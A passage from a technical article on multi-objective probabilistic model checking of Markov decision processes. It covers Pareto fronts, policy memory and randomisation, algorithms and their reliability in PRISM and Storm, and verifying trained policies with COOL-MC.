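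|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 | a3 |
| 0.25 and 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.8 | a2 and a3 with probability 1/2 each |
| 0.55 and 0.25 | 3 | 0.58 | a1 and a3 with probability 1/2 each |
| 0.55 and 0.3 | 3.05 | 0.63 | none |

Only an equal mixture of a1 and a3 meets the thresholds 0.55 and 0.25. Meeting them requires 5x + y to equal 3, which rules out a2, and no other mixture of a1 and a3 gives both values.

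Raising the second threshold to 0.3 makes the pair unachievable, although a1 meets the first threshold on its own and a2 easily meets the second. Under the inequality, the operator can keep 0.55 for P1 and get at most 0.25 for P2, or keep 0.3 for P2 and get at most 0.54 for P1.

The two edges have very different slopes. Starting from a3, each percentage point gained for P1 means losing five for P2, while gaining five points for P2 means losing a little over eight for P1.

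The example also shows a limitation of training on a weighted sum. Suppose the reward is w points for reaching P1 and 1 point for reaching P2. The best choice is a2 if w is below 0.6, a3 if w is between 0.6 and 5, and a1 if w is above 5. At exactly 5, a1, a3 and all mixtures of the two score 3. As w increases past 5, the best point therefore jumps from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0), and no weight makes the point (0.55, 0.25) between them the only best choice. Luo and Pappas (2026) make the same criticism in general in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, where they say that even trying all possible weights is not enough to construct the whole front.

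### When a policy needs memory

The linear program relied on absorbing targets. If the system can leave one target and go on to another, the best action may depend on which targets it has already reached.

In a small example adapted from *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019), a robot in a hallway has to visit a shelf and an exit. After visiting the shelf, it gets back to the hallway with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks down. It cannot return from the exit. The sensible plan is to go to the shelf first and then to the exit, which reaches the shelf with probability 1 and the exit with probability 0.8.

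No memoryless policy can do this. If the robot goes to the shelf with probability p whenever it is in the hallway, it reaches the shelf with probability p and the exit with probability (1 − p)/(1 − 0.8p). With p = 0.9, it reaches the exit with probability only about 0.36. With p = 1, it keeps returning to the shelf until it breaks down.

One bit of memory that records whether the robot has visited the shelf solves the problem. The model checker can add this bit to the model by making two copies of the hallway, one for before the visit and one for after. A memoryless policy on the enlarged model can act differently in the two copies, so the linear program works again.

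With k targets, the model may need 2ᵏ copies, one for each set of targets the system could have visited. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) shows that the memory a policy needs can grow exponentially with the number of targets. In its example, the system first turns left or right at random at n junctions in a row. The policy then chooses left or right at n more junctions, and the requirements force each choice to be the opposite of the corresponding random turn. With n = 10, there are 20 requirements and the policy needs at least 1,024 memory states, even if it can randomise.

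The problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of targets, even when every threshold is 1. The proof encodes a logical formula in which chance sets some variables and the policy sets the others, with each clause as a target.

The problem takes much less computation if the targets are nested, with each set containing the next, such as a charging area, the docks in it and the fast docks among them. For n targets, only n + 1 copies of the model are then needed, because the innermost set visited so far determines which of the others the system has visited. Randour and colleagues solve this case in polynomial time.

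### From temporal properties to reachability

Many properties have no target state. For example, we cannot confirm at any single moment in a run that a robot will return to its charger infinitely often. Etessami and colleagues reduce such properties to reachability in three steps.

First, they build an automaton for each property, which reads the run and records what matters for that property, like the bit for the shelf. They then combine these automata with the MDP, so that each state of the product also tracks the run's progress on every property.

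The next step is to find the end components of the product, which are groups of states in which a policy can keep the system forever while still visiting all of them. For each set R of properties, this analysis identifies the states from which some policy can satisfy every property in R with probability 1.

Finally, they give each such state an extra action that leads to a new absorbing state for R. Reaching that state counts as success for every property in R. The linear program then computes the probability with which the system should reach each new state. In the real system, the policy follows the solution until it would take one of the extra actions, then switches permanently to a policy that satisfies the properties in the corresponding set R.

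The switch can require memory and randomisation together. Suppose a robot patrols one room and can go through a one-way door to patrol another, and it should have a nonzero probability of visiting each room infinitely often. A deterministic policy either uses the door or doesn't, so one of the two probabilities is zero. A memoryless randomised policy that might use the door will eventually do so with probability 1. The robot can meet both requirements by tossing a coin on the first visit and remembering the result. Etessami and colleagues use a small MDP of this kind to show that even such weak requirements can need both memory and randomisation.

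### How hard the problem is

For absorbing targets, deciding whether a list of thresholds is achievable takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the query. For general temporal properties, it takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but up to doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. The worst case is no better for a single formula.

If each requirement is only that a property hold "with probability 1" or "with probability above 0", Etessami and colleagues search the graph of possible transitions instead of solving a linear program. The answer then depends only on which transitions can happen, so it is still right if the modeller has identified those correctly but estimated their probabilities badly.

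Listing the whole front is harder than testing one point. Even with two targets, the front of an MDP with n states can have at least n^(c · log n) corners for some positive constant c. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n, so no algorithm can always list the corners in polynomial time.

The proof starts from road networks in which each road has two weights, such as time and toll. Earlier work had shown that the number of best compromises between total time and total toll can grow this fast. Etessami and colleagues turn such a network into an MDP. At each junction the policy picks a road, and with probability 1/2 the system moves along it. Otherwise it stops in a red target, a blue target or a dead end. Quick roads give a better chance of stopping in red, and roads with low tolls a better chance of stopping in blue. The system is less likely to reach later roads, so the construction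 compensates by making their probabilities of stopping in red or blue larger. Each corner of the network's front then becomes a corner of the MDP's front.

Approximating the front takes much less computation than finding it exactly. An ε-approximate front is a set of achievable points such that, for every achievable r, the set contains a point t with r ≤ (1 + ε)t in every coordinate. In the three-action example with ε = 0.1, the point (0.55, 0.25) can stand in for every point on the front between itself and (0.6, 0), because 1.1 · 0.55 = 0.605, which is greater than 0.6. For a fixed number of properties, Etessami and colleagues compute such a set in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. The time is exponential in the number of properties, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, so approximating the front for ten properties can take far longer than for two.

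### Deterministic, memoryless policies only

If the linear program is infeasible, no policy can achieve the combination of properties, so the result also applies to an operator who will deploy a deterministic, memoryless network. Such a network may still be unable to achieve the combination when the program is feasible, because doing so can require memory as well as randomisation.

Restricting the question to deterministic memoryless policies makes it NP-complete, even for two targets. Delgrange and colleagues prove this with the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a given total. In an example with the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the total 9, the system moves at random to one of three states, with probabilities 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15, and in each state the policy chooses between two targets. The thresholds are 9/15 for the first target and 6/15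 for the second. They add up to 1, so the policy has to match them exactly. A deterministic policy could do so only if some of the three numbers added up to 9, but no combination of them does. A randomised policy can match both thresholds by choosing the first target with probability 0.6 in every state.

The front also loses its convex shape, so weighted sums can miss good policies. Suppose a3 gave the point (0.2, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.5). It would still be on the front for deterministic policies, because neither a1 nor a2 is at least as good for both targets. But with a reward of w for P1 and 1 for P2, a3 beats a2 only if w is above 1.5 and beats a1 only if w is below 1.25. No w meets both conditions, so no weighted reward would make a3 the best choice, even though it is the only deterministic option with some chance of reaching each target.

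Delgrange and colleagues search the restricted set by adding a 0-or-1 variable for each state and action and giving the resulting program to a solver for such problems. Trying the policies one by one would be infeasible, since many of their test models have more than 10^10,000 policies. With a precision of 1% of each objective's range, the search took less than 7 minutes on a drone model with about 200,000 states. But a model's size didn't reliably predict the running time. The search took 34 minutes on a job-scheduling model with 117 states and three objectives, and it didn't finish in two hours on a 1,795-state model of processes competing for a shared resource.

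With a little memory, a deterministic policy can recover some of what it loses by not randomising. Suppose one action reaches the second target half the time and otherwise leaves the system where it is, while another action leads straight to the first target. To reach the first target with probability 1/8, a deterministic policy can try the first action up to three times and switch if every attempt fails. It relies on the environment's randomness instead of randomising its own choices, but it has to count its attempts, and smaller probabilities require longer counts. On one of the benchmarks, Delgrange and colleagues found that policies with just two memory states did noticeably better than memoryless ones. *Verification of multi-objective Markov models* (Quatmann, 2023) also covers policies with limited memory and no randomisation, as part of a wider set of methods for the model checker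 Storm.

### Whether to accept a randomised policy

Some requirements can only be met by a randomised policy. In the simplest case, given by Randour and colleagues, two actions lead to two different outcomes, and each outcome must have probability at least 1/2. If the outcomes are which of two clients with an equal claim gets a single free slot, tossing a fair coin is also the obvious choice.

A policy may need very little randomisation. Luo and Pappas study long-run average costs in models where the system settles into the same kind of long-run behaviour wherever it starts. In these models, the policies at two neighbouring corners of the front differ in only one state, so a policy for a point on the edge between them needs to randomise only in that state. In one of their examples, a sensor must save energy but also keep a remote receiver up to date. The policy at each corner uses a fixed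 threshold to decide when to transmit, so a policy for a point between two neighbouring corners randomises only where their decisions differ.

Delgrange and colleagues list three practical objections to randomisation. It makes behaviour harder to reproduce and therefore harder to debug. People often dislike it in medicine, and a manufacturer wants all its products to have the same design, "not a random one". Choosing a deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and recording the choice would help with debugging, but would do little to address the other two objections.

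A more basic problem is that the guarantee is an average over the coin toss. Suppose a robot may collide in at most 2% of runs, and its policy chooses with equal probability between a controller that never collides and one that collides in 4% of runs. The policy meets the requirement, but half the runs have twice the permitted risk. The average is probably what matters for a fleet making thousands of deliveries in the same streets, and it makes sense for the commuter, who makes the same trip every day. It is less reassuring for a patient who has one operation, or when the operator knows which controller is running and could have used the safer one.

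Main and Randour show that, if all the expected values are finite, randomisation is useful only for balancing one property against another. An operator who ranks the properties and improves them in that order can always find a deterministic policy that does at least as well as a given randomised one, though it may need memory. An operator who is willing to move to a corner of the front can also use a deterministic policy, but the corner may be far from the values they wanted. In the three-action example, someone who wants (0.55, 0.25) without randomising has to accept either a probability of 0.5 for P1 or no chance of reaching P2.

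## How model checkers compute the trade-off, and how reliable their answers are

The linear program from the previous section needs at least one variable for every state outside the targets, so it soon becomes too large for a computer's memory. Most tools now use a different method by default. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) describes how to build up the front piece by piece by solving a series of single-reward problems.

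### One weighted sum at a time

Because the achievable set is convex, the model checker only has to find the corners of the front, each of which maximises some weighted sum of the properties. It can do this as follows:

1. Choose a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 for each property i.
2. Find a policy σ that maximises the weighted sum w₁ · t₁(σ) + … + wₖ · tₖ(σ).
3. Compute each tᵢ(σ) separately. Together these values are an achievable point q.
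4. Draw the line through q on which the weighted sum stays the same (with three or more properties, a plane). Any point beyond the line has a weighted sum above the maximum, so no policy can achieve it.
5. Compare the points found so far, and the mixtures of them, with the region that the lines enclose. If there is still a gap, choose new weights that point into it and repeat.

Step 2 is an ordinary single-reward problem. The model checker gives a reward of wᵢ the first time a run enters target i, so the expected total reward equals the weighted sum. If a property should have a low probability, its reward is negative. Value iteration then finds the best policy. In step 3, the model checker fixes that policy and, for each property, solves similar equations without the maximum.

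Value iteration also makes step bounds practical. A linear program would need a separate copy of the model for every number of steps remaining. Value iteration can first solve the part of the query with no time limit, then apply the equations once for each step within the limit. The resulting policy has a separate rule for each of those steps, followed by one rule for the rest of the run.

The model checker can often answer an achievability query without computing the whole front. It picks weights that give the thresholds a higher weighted sum than every point found so far. If that sum also exceeds the maximum from step 2, the answer is "no". Otherwise, it adds the new point and checks whether some mixture now meets the thresholds. If so, the answer is "yes", and it returns a policy that randomly picks one of the deterministic policies from step 2 at the start of the run and follows it.

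For a numerical query, the model checker tracks the best value that the mixtures can reach within the other limits. It stops when the lines show that no policy can do better.

In the worst case, the number of rounds grows with the number of faces of the front, which can be exponential in the size of the model. Forejt and colleagues usually needed few rounds in their experiments.

### The three-action example, round by round

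In the three-action example, x is the probability of reaching P1 and y that of reaching P2. The method finds the exact front in five rounds:

| Weights for P1 and P2 | Best action | Achievable point | Limit on all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a1 | (0.6, 0) | x ≤ 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | a2 | (0, 0.8) | y ≤ 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | a3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8x + 0.6y ≤ 0.7 |
| (0.6, 1) | a2 or a3 | nothing new | 0.6x + y ≤ 0.8 |
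| (5, 1) | a1 or a3 | nothing new | 5x + y ≤ 3 |

The first two rounds each optimise one property alone. They establish that every point on the line between (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8) is achievable, and that no point outside the rectangle with its corner at (0.6, 0.8) is. The front could lie anywhere between that line and the rectangle's outer edges.

The weight vector (0.8, 0.6) is perpendicular to the line through a1 and a2, so both actions have the same weighted sum, 0.48. Action a3 has a higher sum, 0.7, so it becomes a new corner. This shrinks the gap to two triangles. One has its tip at (0.275, 0.8), about 0.14 from the nearest point known to be achievable, and the other has its tip at about (0.6, 0.37), half as far from the nearest such point.

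*Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2020) describes the usual rule, which is to try the larger gap first. The weights (0.6, 1) match the slope of the edge between a2 and a3. The maximum weighted sum is 0.8, which both actions already reach, so no policy lies above that edge. The same check with weights (5, 1) rules out any policy above the other edge, so no gap remains.

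As noted in the previous section, no weights make (0.55, 0.25) the only best choice. This is a problem when training a single policy on a weighted reward, but the model checker avoids it because it can reach any point on an edge by mixing the two ends.

Some achievability queries end earlier. The thresholds 0.25 and 0.65 are known to be achievable after the third round, because they lie halfway between a2 and a3. The third round also rules out 0.6 and 0.7, because their weighted sum is 0.9 and the maximum is 0.7. The thresholds 0.55 and 0.3 are much closer to the front, and only the weights (5, 1) rule them out, because their weighted sum is 3.05 and the maximum is 3.

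### How it compared with linear programming

In 2012, Forejt and colleagues compared their method with an existing implementation of the linear program, on a PC with 8 GB of memory. Some of their results for numerical queries with two objectives were:

| Model | States | Linear program | Weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address assignment in a network, with a deadline | 29,572 | 5.3 s | 1.7 s |
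| Scheduling of tasks | 31,965 | 59 s | 6.1 s |
| Agreement between three processes | 61,017 | 144 s | 0.9 s |
| Agreement between three processes, larger version | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.8 s |
| Scheduling of tasks, larger version | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 s |

The advantage ranged from a factor of about 3 in the first row to more than 150 in the third. The more lasting benefit was probably lower memory use, since the largest model in the last row had about 20 times as many states as any that the linear program could handle. Answering the numerical query on that model took eight rounds, and approximating the whole front took ten rounds and about an hour and a half.

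Adding a third objective can make the Pareto front take much longer to compute. For a model of agents forming teams, with 907,993 states, computing the front took 6 rounds and 13 seconds with two objectives, and 57 rounds and 142 seconds with three.

### What PRISM and Storm support

In PRISM's query language, a multi-objective query starts with the word "multi". This one asks for the highest probability of reaching P1 among the policies that reach P2 with probability at least 0.3:

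`multi(Pmax=? [ F "P1" ], P>=0.3 [ F "P2" ])`

For the three-action example, the exact answer is 0.54. If the user replaces `Pmax=?` with a threshold, the query becomes an achievability query. If both objectives have `Pmax=?`, PRISM approximates the Pareto front.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compares the multi-objective features of several model checkers. PRISM and Storm differ mainly in these respects:

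| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | MDPs | MDPs and Markov automata, which add random delays |
| Reachability and expected total reward | yes | yes |
| Long-run average reward | no | yes |
| Limits on resources used | number of steps only | any reward, such as energy |
| Temporal logic properties | yes | only with a ranking of the properties |
| Pareto fronts | two objectives | two or more objectives |

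Storm can also restrict the search to deterministic policies with limited memory. PRISM has some smaller restrictions that are easy to overlook. For example, according to its manual, multi-objective queries count only rewards on transitions, so a model that records energy use as a reward on states needs rewriting first.

The loop of weights, points and lines works for any kind of property if the tool can maximise a weighted sum. Storm's support for long-run averages comes from Quatmann and Katoen, who do this in two stages. They first compute the best average that a policy can achieve by staying in each end component forever. Then they shrink each component to a single state with an extra action, "stay here", that gives a one-time reward equal to this average. This leaves a total-reward problem, so they can add other total rewards, such as penalties incurred on the way to the component.

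Before this, the main tool for queries about several long-run averages was MultiGain, an extension of PRISM that uses linear programming. In the 2024 comparison, MultiGain and Storm gave the same answers to all 20 such queries, and Storm was faster.

### Stopping too early

Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a small ε in a round. The remaining error can be larger than ε, as in the task example, because values can change slowly while still far from correct.

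In that example, every update removes 40% of the remaining error. The error is then only 1.5 times the last change, so the rule works fairly well. If every update removed only a millionth of the error, the error would be about a million times the last change.

Value iteration can stop far from the true value. Suppose a machine runs until it either shuts down safely or breaks down. Each hour, it has a probability of 0.0000005 of shutting down safely and the same probability of breaking down. The two outcomes are equally likely, so it eventually shuts down safely with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0 and gets 0.0000005 after one round. This change is smaller than the stopping threshold that Forejt and colleagues used, ε = 10⁻⁶, so the algorithm stops and returns 0.0000005 instead of 0.5.

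Some tools measure the change relative to the current value instead. Value iteration then continues for almost 700,000 rounds, but it still stops near 0.25, half the true value.

The error can produce a wrong verdict in either direction. If the requirement is a safe shutdown with probability at least 0.4, the model checker returns "no" although the machine meets it. If the requirement is a breakdown with probability at most 0.1, it returns "yes" although the machine breaks down half the time. The second mistake is more dangerous, and it can occur with any upper limit on the probability of a bad event, because value iteration approaches that probability from below.

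In the multi-objective method, both the points and the lines can be wrong. If step 2 underestimates the maximum, the line is too close to the origin and cuts off combinations that some policy can achieve. If step 3 underestimates a collision probability, the model checker reports a point as achievable when it may not be.

### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration solves the stopping problem by using the same equations to compute a second series of values that starts at 1 instead of 0. The true value always lies between the two series, so the model checker can stop when they are within ε of each other.

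For the machine, the first round gives a lower bound of 0.0000005 and an upper bound of 0.9999995, and this wide gap shows that the computation has barely started. The bounds come within 10⁻⁶ of each other after about 14 million rounds. In the task example, the lower bounds for the decision state are 0.5, 0.6, 0.66 and so on, and the upper bounds are 0.9, 0.84, 0.804 and so on. After 13 updates, they are less than 0.001 apart.

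However, the upper series can get stuck at a wrong solution. If the task example includes the waiting action described earlier, the series stops at 1 for the start and 0.9 for the decision state. To prevent this, the model checker has to first find the end components and merge each into a single state, which removes the option of waiting forever.

Expected rewards pose another difficulty, because a total such as energy use has no natural upper limit to start from. The method in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) doesn't need one, because it computes an upper bound along the way from the probability that a run is still undecided. In tests on 130 combinations of models and properties, a version that solves the model part by part was the fastest of the methods with guaranteed bounds. It was also about as fast as standard value iteration, which doesn't guarantee its bounds. The implementation in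 Storm also supports multi-objective queries.

For those queries, the points and lines need bounds too. Quatmann and Katoen require step 2 to return a policy σ and an upper bound v on the maximum weighted sum. They draw the line at v, and they take the point from the values of σ itself. The front then lies between the points and the lines even if σ is not quite the best policy. (If the values of σ are themselves approximate, the point has to use their lower bounds.)

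Suppose that, for the weights (0.8, 0.6) in the three-action example, the solver can show only that the maximum is at most 0.71. The line moves out slightly, from 0.7 to 0.71, and thresholds between the two positions stay undecided until the solver runs again with a smaller ε. This is inconvenient, but better than a wrong verdict. The user can stop the computation at any time and still have valid bounds on both sides.

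According to its manual, PRISM does not support interval iteration for multi-objective queries. The results that value iteration gives for these queries therefore have no guaranteed error bound.

### Rounding

Even when a method's bounds are mathematically correct, its answers can be wrong, because most tools store probabilities as floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. If a robot can collide in two ways, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, it meets the requirement of a collision probability of at most 0.3, but a program that adds the two numbers and compares the result with 0.3 will report a violation. Rounding can also hide a violation. A probability of 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁷ exceeds a limit of 0.5, but the computer stores it as exactly 0.5.

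Such a tiny error matters little in a probability itself, but it can flip a true-or-false verdict, and other results may depend on that verdict. PCTL allows one requirement inside another, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches a state from which it collides with probability at most 0.3". If rounding changes the inner verdict from true to false for some state, that state no longer counts as a target, and the outer probability could fall from 1 to 0.

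*Probabilistic Model Checking and Reliability of Results* (Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues, 2008) describes an example for which several leading tools of the time gave "completely wrong results" because of inexact computation.

Multi-objective queries are especially prone to this problem if the user takes thresholds from the front. The numerical query above returns 0.54 for P1 when P2 must have at least 0.3. To get a policy, the user might then enter 0.54 and 0.3 as the thresholds of an achievability query. This point lies exactly on the boundary of the achievable set, so even a tiny error can change the answer. Asking for 0.539 instead avoids the problem and lowers the threshold for P1 by only 0.001.

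Rounding errors can still make the bounds from interval iteration wrong, for example by pushing a lower bound above the true value. A tool can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It can also calculate with exact fractions, but this is slow when their numerators and denominators become very long.

### How often the tools are wrong

These problems occur in practice. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* ran PRISM, Storm and a third model checker, EPMC, on 46 achievability queries about reachability and total reward. The tools disagreed on 12 of them. Each query had a yes-or-no answer, so at least one tool must have been wrong on each of the 12. The comparison does not settle which tool was right, because finding the correct answer "is not trivial".

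The queries were meant to be difficult, with each threshold at roughly 90% of the best value for that objective alone, so errors may well be less common in everyday use. But the tools' agreement on the other 34 queries is not very strong evidence that those answers were correct, because all three use the method of Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker with value iteration by default and could all stop too early on the same model.

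Van Wijk looked for the causes of these disagreements in a 2024 thesis at the University of Twente, *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking*. Van Wijk found several mistakes in leading model checkers, traced their origins and fixed most of them, so newer versions may disagree less often. Van Wijk also reimplemented the most common multi-objective algorithms in another set of tools, the Modest Toolset, and found several mistakes in the published papers. An error in a paper is harder to catch by comparing tools, because every tool that follows the paper may contain the same error.

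Van Wijk then worked with Arnd Hartmanns and Tim Quatmann on *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026). According to RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026*, their tools approximate the answer from above and below until the two approximations converge on a sound result. For users who need a reliable answer, such tools are better than ones that stop when the values seem to have settled.

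### Certificates and witnesses

A sound algorithm can still be implemented with a programming error, so a model checker may return a wrong verdict. Baier and colleagues study algorithms that return a certificate along with the verdict. A simple, independent program can use this data to confirm the verdict without repeating the whole computation.

If the verdict is "yes, some policy meets the thresholds", the expected action counts n(s, a) from the linear program can serve as the certificate. The checking program only has to put them into the flow equations and the threshold inequalities. In the three-action example with thresholds 0.55 and 0.25, the certificate is n₁ = 0.5, n₂ = 0 and n₃ = 0.5. The checker confirms that

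- the three numbers add up to 1;
- the probability of reaching P1 is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.55;
- the probability of reaching P2 is 0.8 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

A "no" is harder to prove because it concerns every policy. The certificate for it consists of a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 for each property and a number x(s) ≥ 0 for each state s outside the targets. For every state s and every action a available there, these numbers must satisfy

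x(s) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ · P(s, a, Fᵢ) + Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where Fᵢ is the i-th target set and the second sum covers the states outside the targets. The first sum on the right is the expected weighted reward for entering a target in the next step, and the second is a bound on the reward that may follow later. If the inequality holds everywhere, no policy can have a weighted sum above x(s) from state s. So if the thresholds have a weighted sum greater than the value x of the starting state, no policy can meet them.

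The weights 5 and 1, with the value 3 for the start state, form such a certificate for the thresholds 0.55 and 0.3. The three actions have weighted sums of 3, 0.8 and 3, none of which exceeds the start state's value of 3, while the thresholds have a weighted sum of 3.05. The model checker took several rounds to find these weights, but they can be checked with only a few multiplications.

A rough certificate is often enough. In the task example, assigning 0.84 to both the start and the decision state, with a weight of 1 for success, satisfies the inequality, because the safe procedure gives 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.84 = 0.804 and the risky one gives 0.5, neither of which exceeds 0.84. This proves that no policy succeeds with probability 0.9, even though the true maximum is 0.75. Ruling out a threshold of 0.76 would require a bound closer to the true maximum.

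The value 0.84 is also one of the intermediate upper bounds that interval iteration computes. These bounds always satisfy the inequality, apart from rounding, so a tool that computes them already produces most of what is needed to certify a "no".

The checker can use exact fractions without much difficulty, because it does one short calculation for each state and action, without iterating. With exact fractions, a rounding error in the solver cannot make a wrong verdict pass the check, though it may make a correct one fail. The main drawback is storage, since a certificate for "no" contains about 2.5 million numbers for a model with 2.5 million states.

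A certificate for "no" can also prove that every policy meets A or B, since this only requires showing that no policy violates both.

A certificate shows that a verdict is right but does little to explain it, so Baier and colleagues also compute witnesses. A witness can be a policy that meets the requirements, or a subsystem, which is a part of the model that is enough to establish the verdict. In the three-action example, action a3 alone achieves the thresholds 0.5 and 0.4, so an engineer can ignore the other two actions. In a model with thousands of states, a small subsystem can show which parts of the design matter for a requirement. Baier and colleagues' program, switss-multi, produces certificates, subsystems and policies from models written in PRISM's language.

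*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* extends these certificates to general temporal properties. The certificate must then also cover the search for end components, which reduces these properties to reachability. The checker can fairly easily confirm that a given group of states is an end component by verifying that the chosen actions never lead out of the group and that every state in it can reach every other. But a "no" answer also depends on the tool having found every end component, and the checker needs further data to confirm that.

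None of these certificates covers the translation of the user's model description into an MDP. If a tool mistranslates the description and leaves out a transition to a collision, it can produce a valid certificate for the wrong MDP. A second, independently written program that builds the MDP from the same description would offer some protection against this.

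## Checking one trained policy against several requirements

Checking a fixed policy against several requirements takes one standard computation per requirement on the Markov chain that the policy induces. Building that chain takes more work, because a neural network stores only weights, which it uses to compute an action from the numbers describing a state.

### From a network to a Markov chain

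COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, builds the chain without analysing the weights. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, a paper on a blood bank's stock of platelets, gives the procedure for a deterministic policy:

1. Start in the initial state.
2. Feed the state to the network and note which action it chooses.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with the probabilities from the MDP. Ignore the other actions.
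4. Do the same for each new state, unless the property is already certain to be true or false there.
5. When no new states are left, pass the chain to Storm, which computes the probability of the property.

Checking the property "eventually collides" does not require exploring past a state in which the robot has just collided. The same policy can therefore have a small chain for one property and a large one for another.

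The chain is often much smaller than the MDP because COOL-MC builds only the states that the policy visits. The platelet MDP has 1,684,220 states, while the chain for one property of the trained policy has 5,209, or about 0.3% as many.

Many other methods do analyse the weights. They can prove, for example, that a robot's network never outputs "forward" when there is an obstacle ahead, for any sensor noise within a given range. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that this problem is NP-hard and that exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Most of these methods analyse one decision at a time, so they don't give the probability that a whole delivery ends in a collision. COOL-MC computes that probability, and the number of layers affects only how long each query takes. However, it must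 query the network in every state the policy can reach, which requires finitely many states and actions and a policy that depends only on the current state.

The result also depends on the software around the network. If the network chooses an action that isn't available in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available one in alphabetical order. A deployed system that handled such cases differently, say by repeating the last action, would have a different chain and possibly a different collision probability.

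COOL-MC can also label each state with the action the policy chooses there, so a requirement can cover the policy's actions as well as their results. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, uses such labels on a policy that treats simulated patients with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy gives 54% of patients the highest dose of fluids without the drugs at some point, and 10% the highest doses of both together.

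### Policies that output action probabilities

Some networks output a probability for each action, and the policy samples an action from these probabilities. For such policies, COOL-MC at first followed only the most likely action. The method in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead follows every action with a probability above zero and weights its transitions by that probability, as in the earlier formula for the induced chain.

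The weighted chain is larger because it includes every state reachable through actions with nonzero probability, even a probability of 0.001. Networks usually compute action probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. In that case, the chain contains every state that any policy could reach.

Gross and Spieker tested both approaches on simplified video games. For comparison, they also checked the whole MDP, which gives the maximum over all policies.

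| Game and property | Most likely action only | All actions, weighted | Maximum over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: collides with an object | 0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

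In every row, the weighted chain has the same number of states as the whole MDP. It has fewer transitions (270,336 instead of 385,024 for Crazy Climber) because it has only one transition from one state to another, even when several actions lead there.

The shortcut gives the right answer for Freeway and Avoidance but not for Crazy Climber. If the climber always takes the most likely action, the probability of a collision is 0, but if it follows the network's actual probabilities, the probability of an eventual collision is 1. The lack of a time limit in the property probably explains much of this difference. If unlikely actions cause a collision in only one step in a thousand, the climber survives 1,000 steps with probability 37% and 10,000 steps with probability below 0.01%. A property with a time limit would be a better measure of how dangerous the policy is. The operator could also deploy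 the version that always takes the most likely action, but that is a different policy and needs its own check.

The models of all three games are small, and checking the whole MDP, which covers every policy, took far less time than checking the trained policy's weighted chain. Almost all the work for a chain goes into building it, one network query at a time. The chain is useful mainly when the whole MDP doesn't fit in memory, and most of the memory saving is lost if the policy gives every action some probability.

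### Three trained policies

In 2026, Gross applied COOL-MC to three practical problems. In the first, the policy manages a stock of platelets by deciding each weekday how many units to order. Ordering too few leads to shortages, but platelets last only about five days, so ordering too many leads to waste. Training penalized the policy five times as much for each unit of unmet demand as for each unit that expired.

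Another paper with the main title *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) covers the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every four years the policy gets a budget of 10 units, and it can spend 1, 2 or 4 of them to improve a bridge. It earns a reward for every year without a failure, with a deduction for the cost of the work.

The third is the sepsis policy, for which the MDP comes from about 17,000 patient records.

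| Task | Property | States in the chain | Trained policy | Best value for this property alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets, 200 steps | stock runs out | 5,209 | 0.029 | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Platelets, 200 steps | store is full | 5,115 | 0.0105 | 0 |
| Bridges, 20 years | a bridge fails | 27,856 | 0.0355 | 0 |
| Bridges, 20 years | a bridge is in critical condition | 13,766 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Bridges, 20 years | a bridge is in poor condition | 5,174 | 0.362 | 0 |
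| Bridges, 20 years | budget runs out | 27,033 | 0.0000012 | 0 |
| Sepsis | patient survives | 717 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Each of the bridge checks took between 6 and 57 seconds. Gross describes the failure probability as "slightly above the theoretical minimum". That seems generous, since it means a 1 in 28 chance that a bridge fails within 20 years when another policy could rule it out. (The rates at which the bridges deteriorate are invented, so the figures say nothing about real bridges.)

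The bridge policy also seems to neglect maintenance towards the end of the 20 years. When Gross altered the policy's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, the probability of a failure rose to 0.075. Training didn't penalize the policy for a failure in year 21, and a property that covers only 20 years doesn't count one either.

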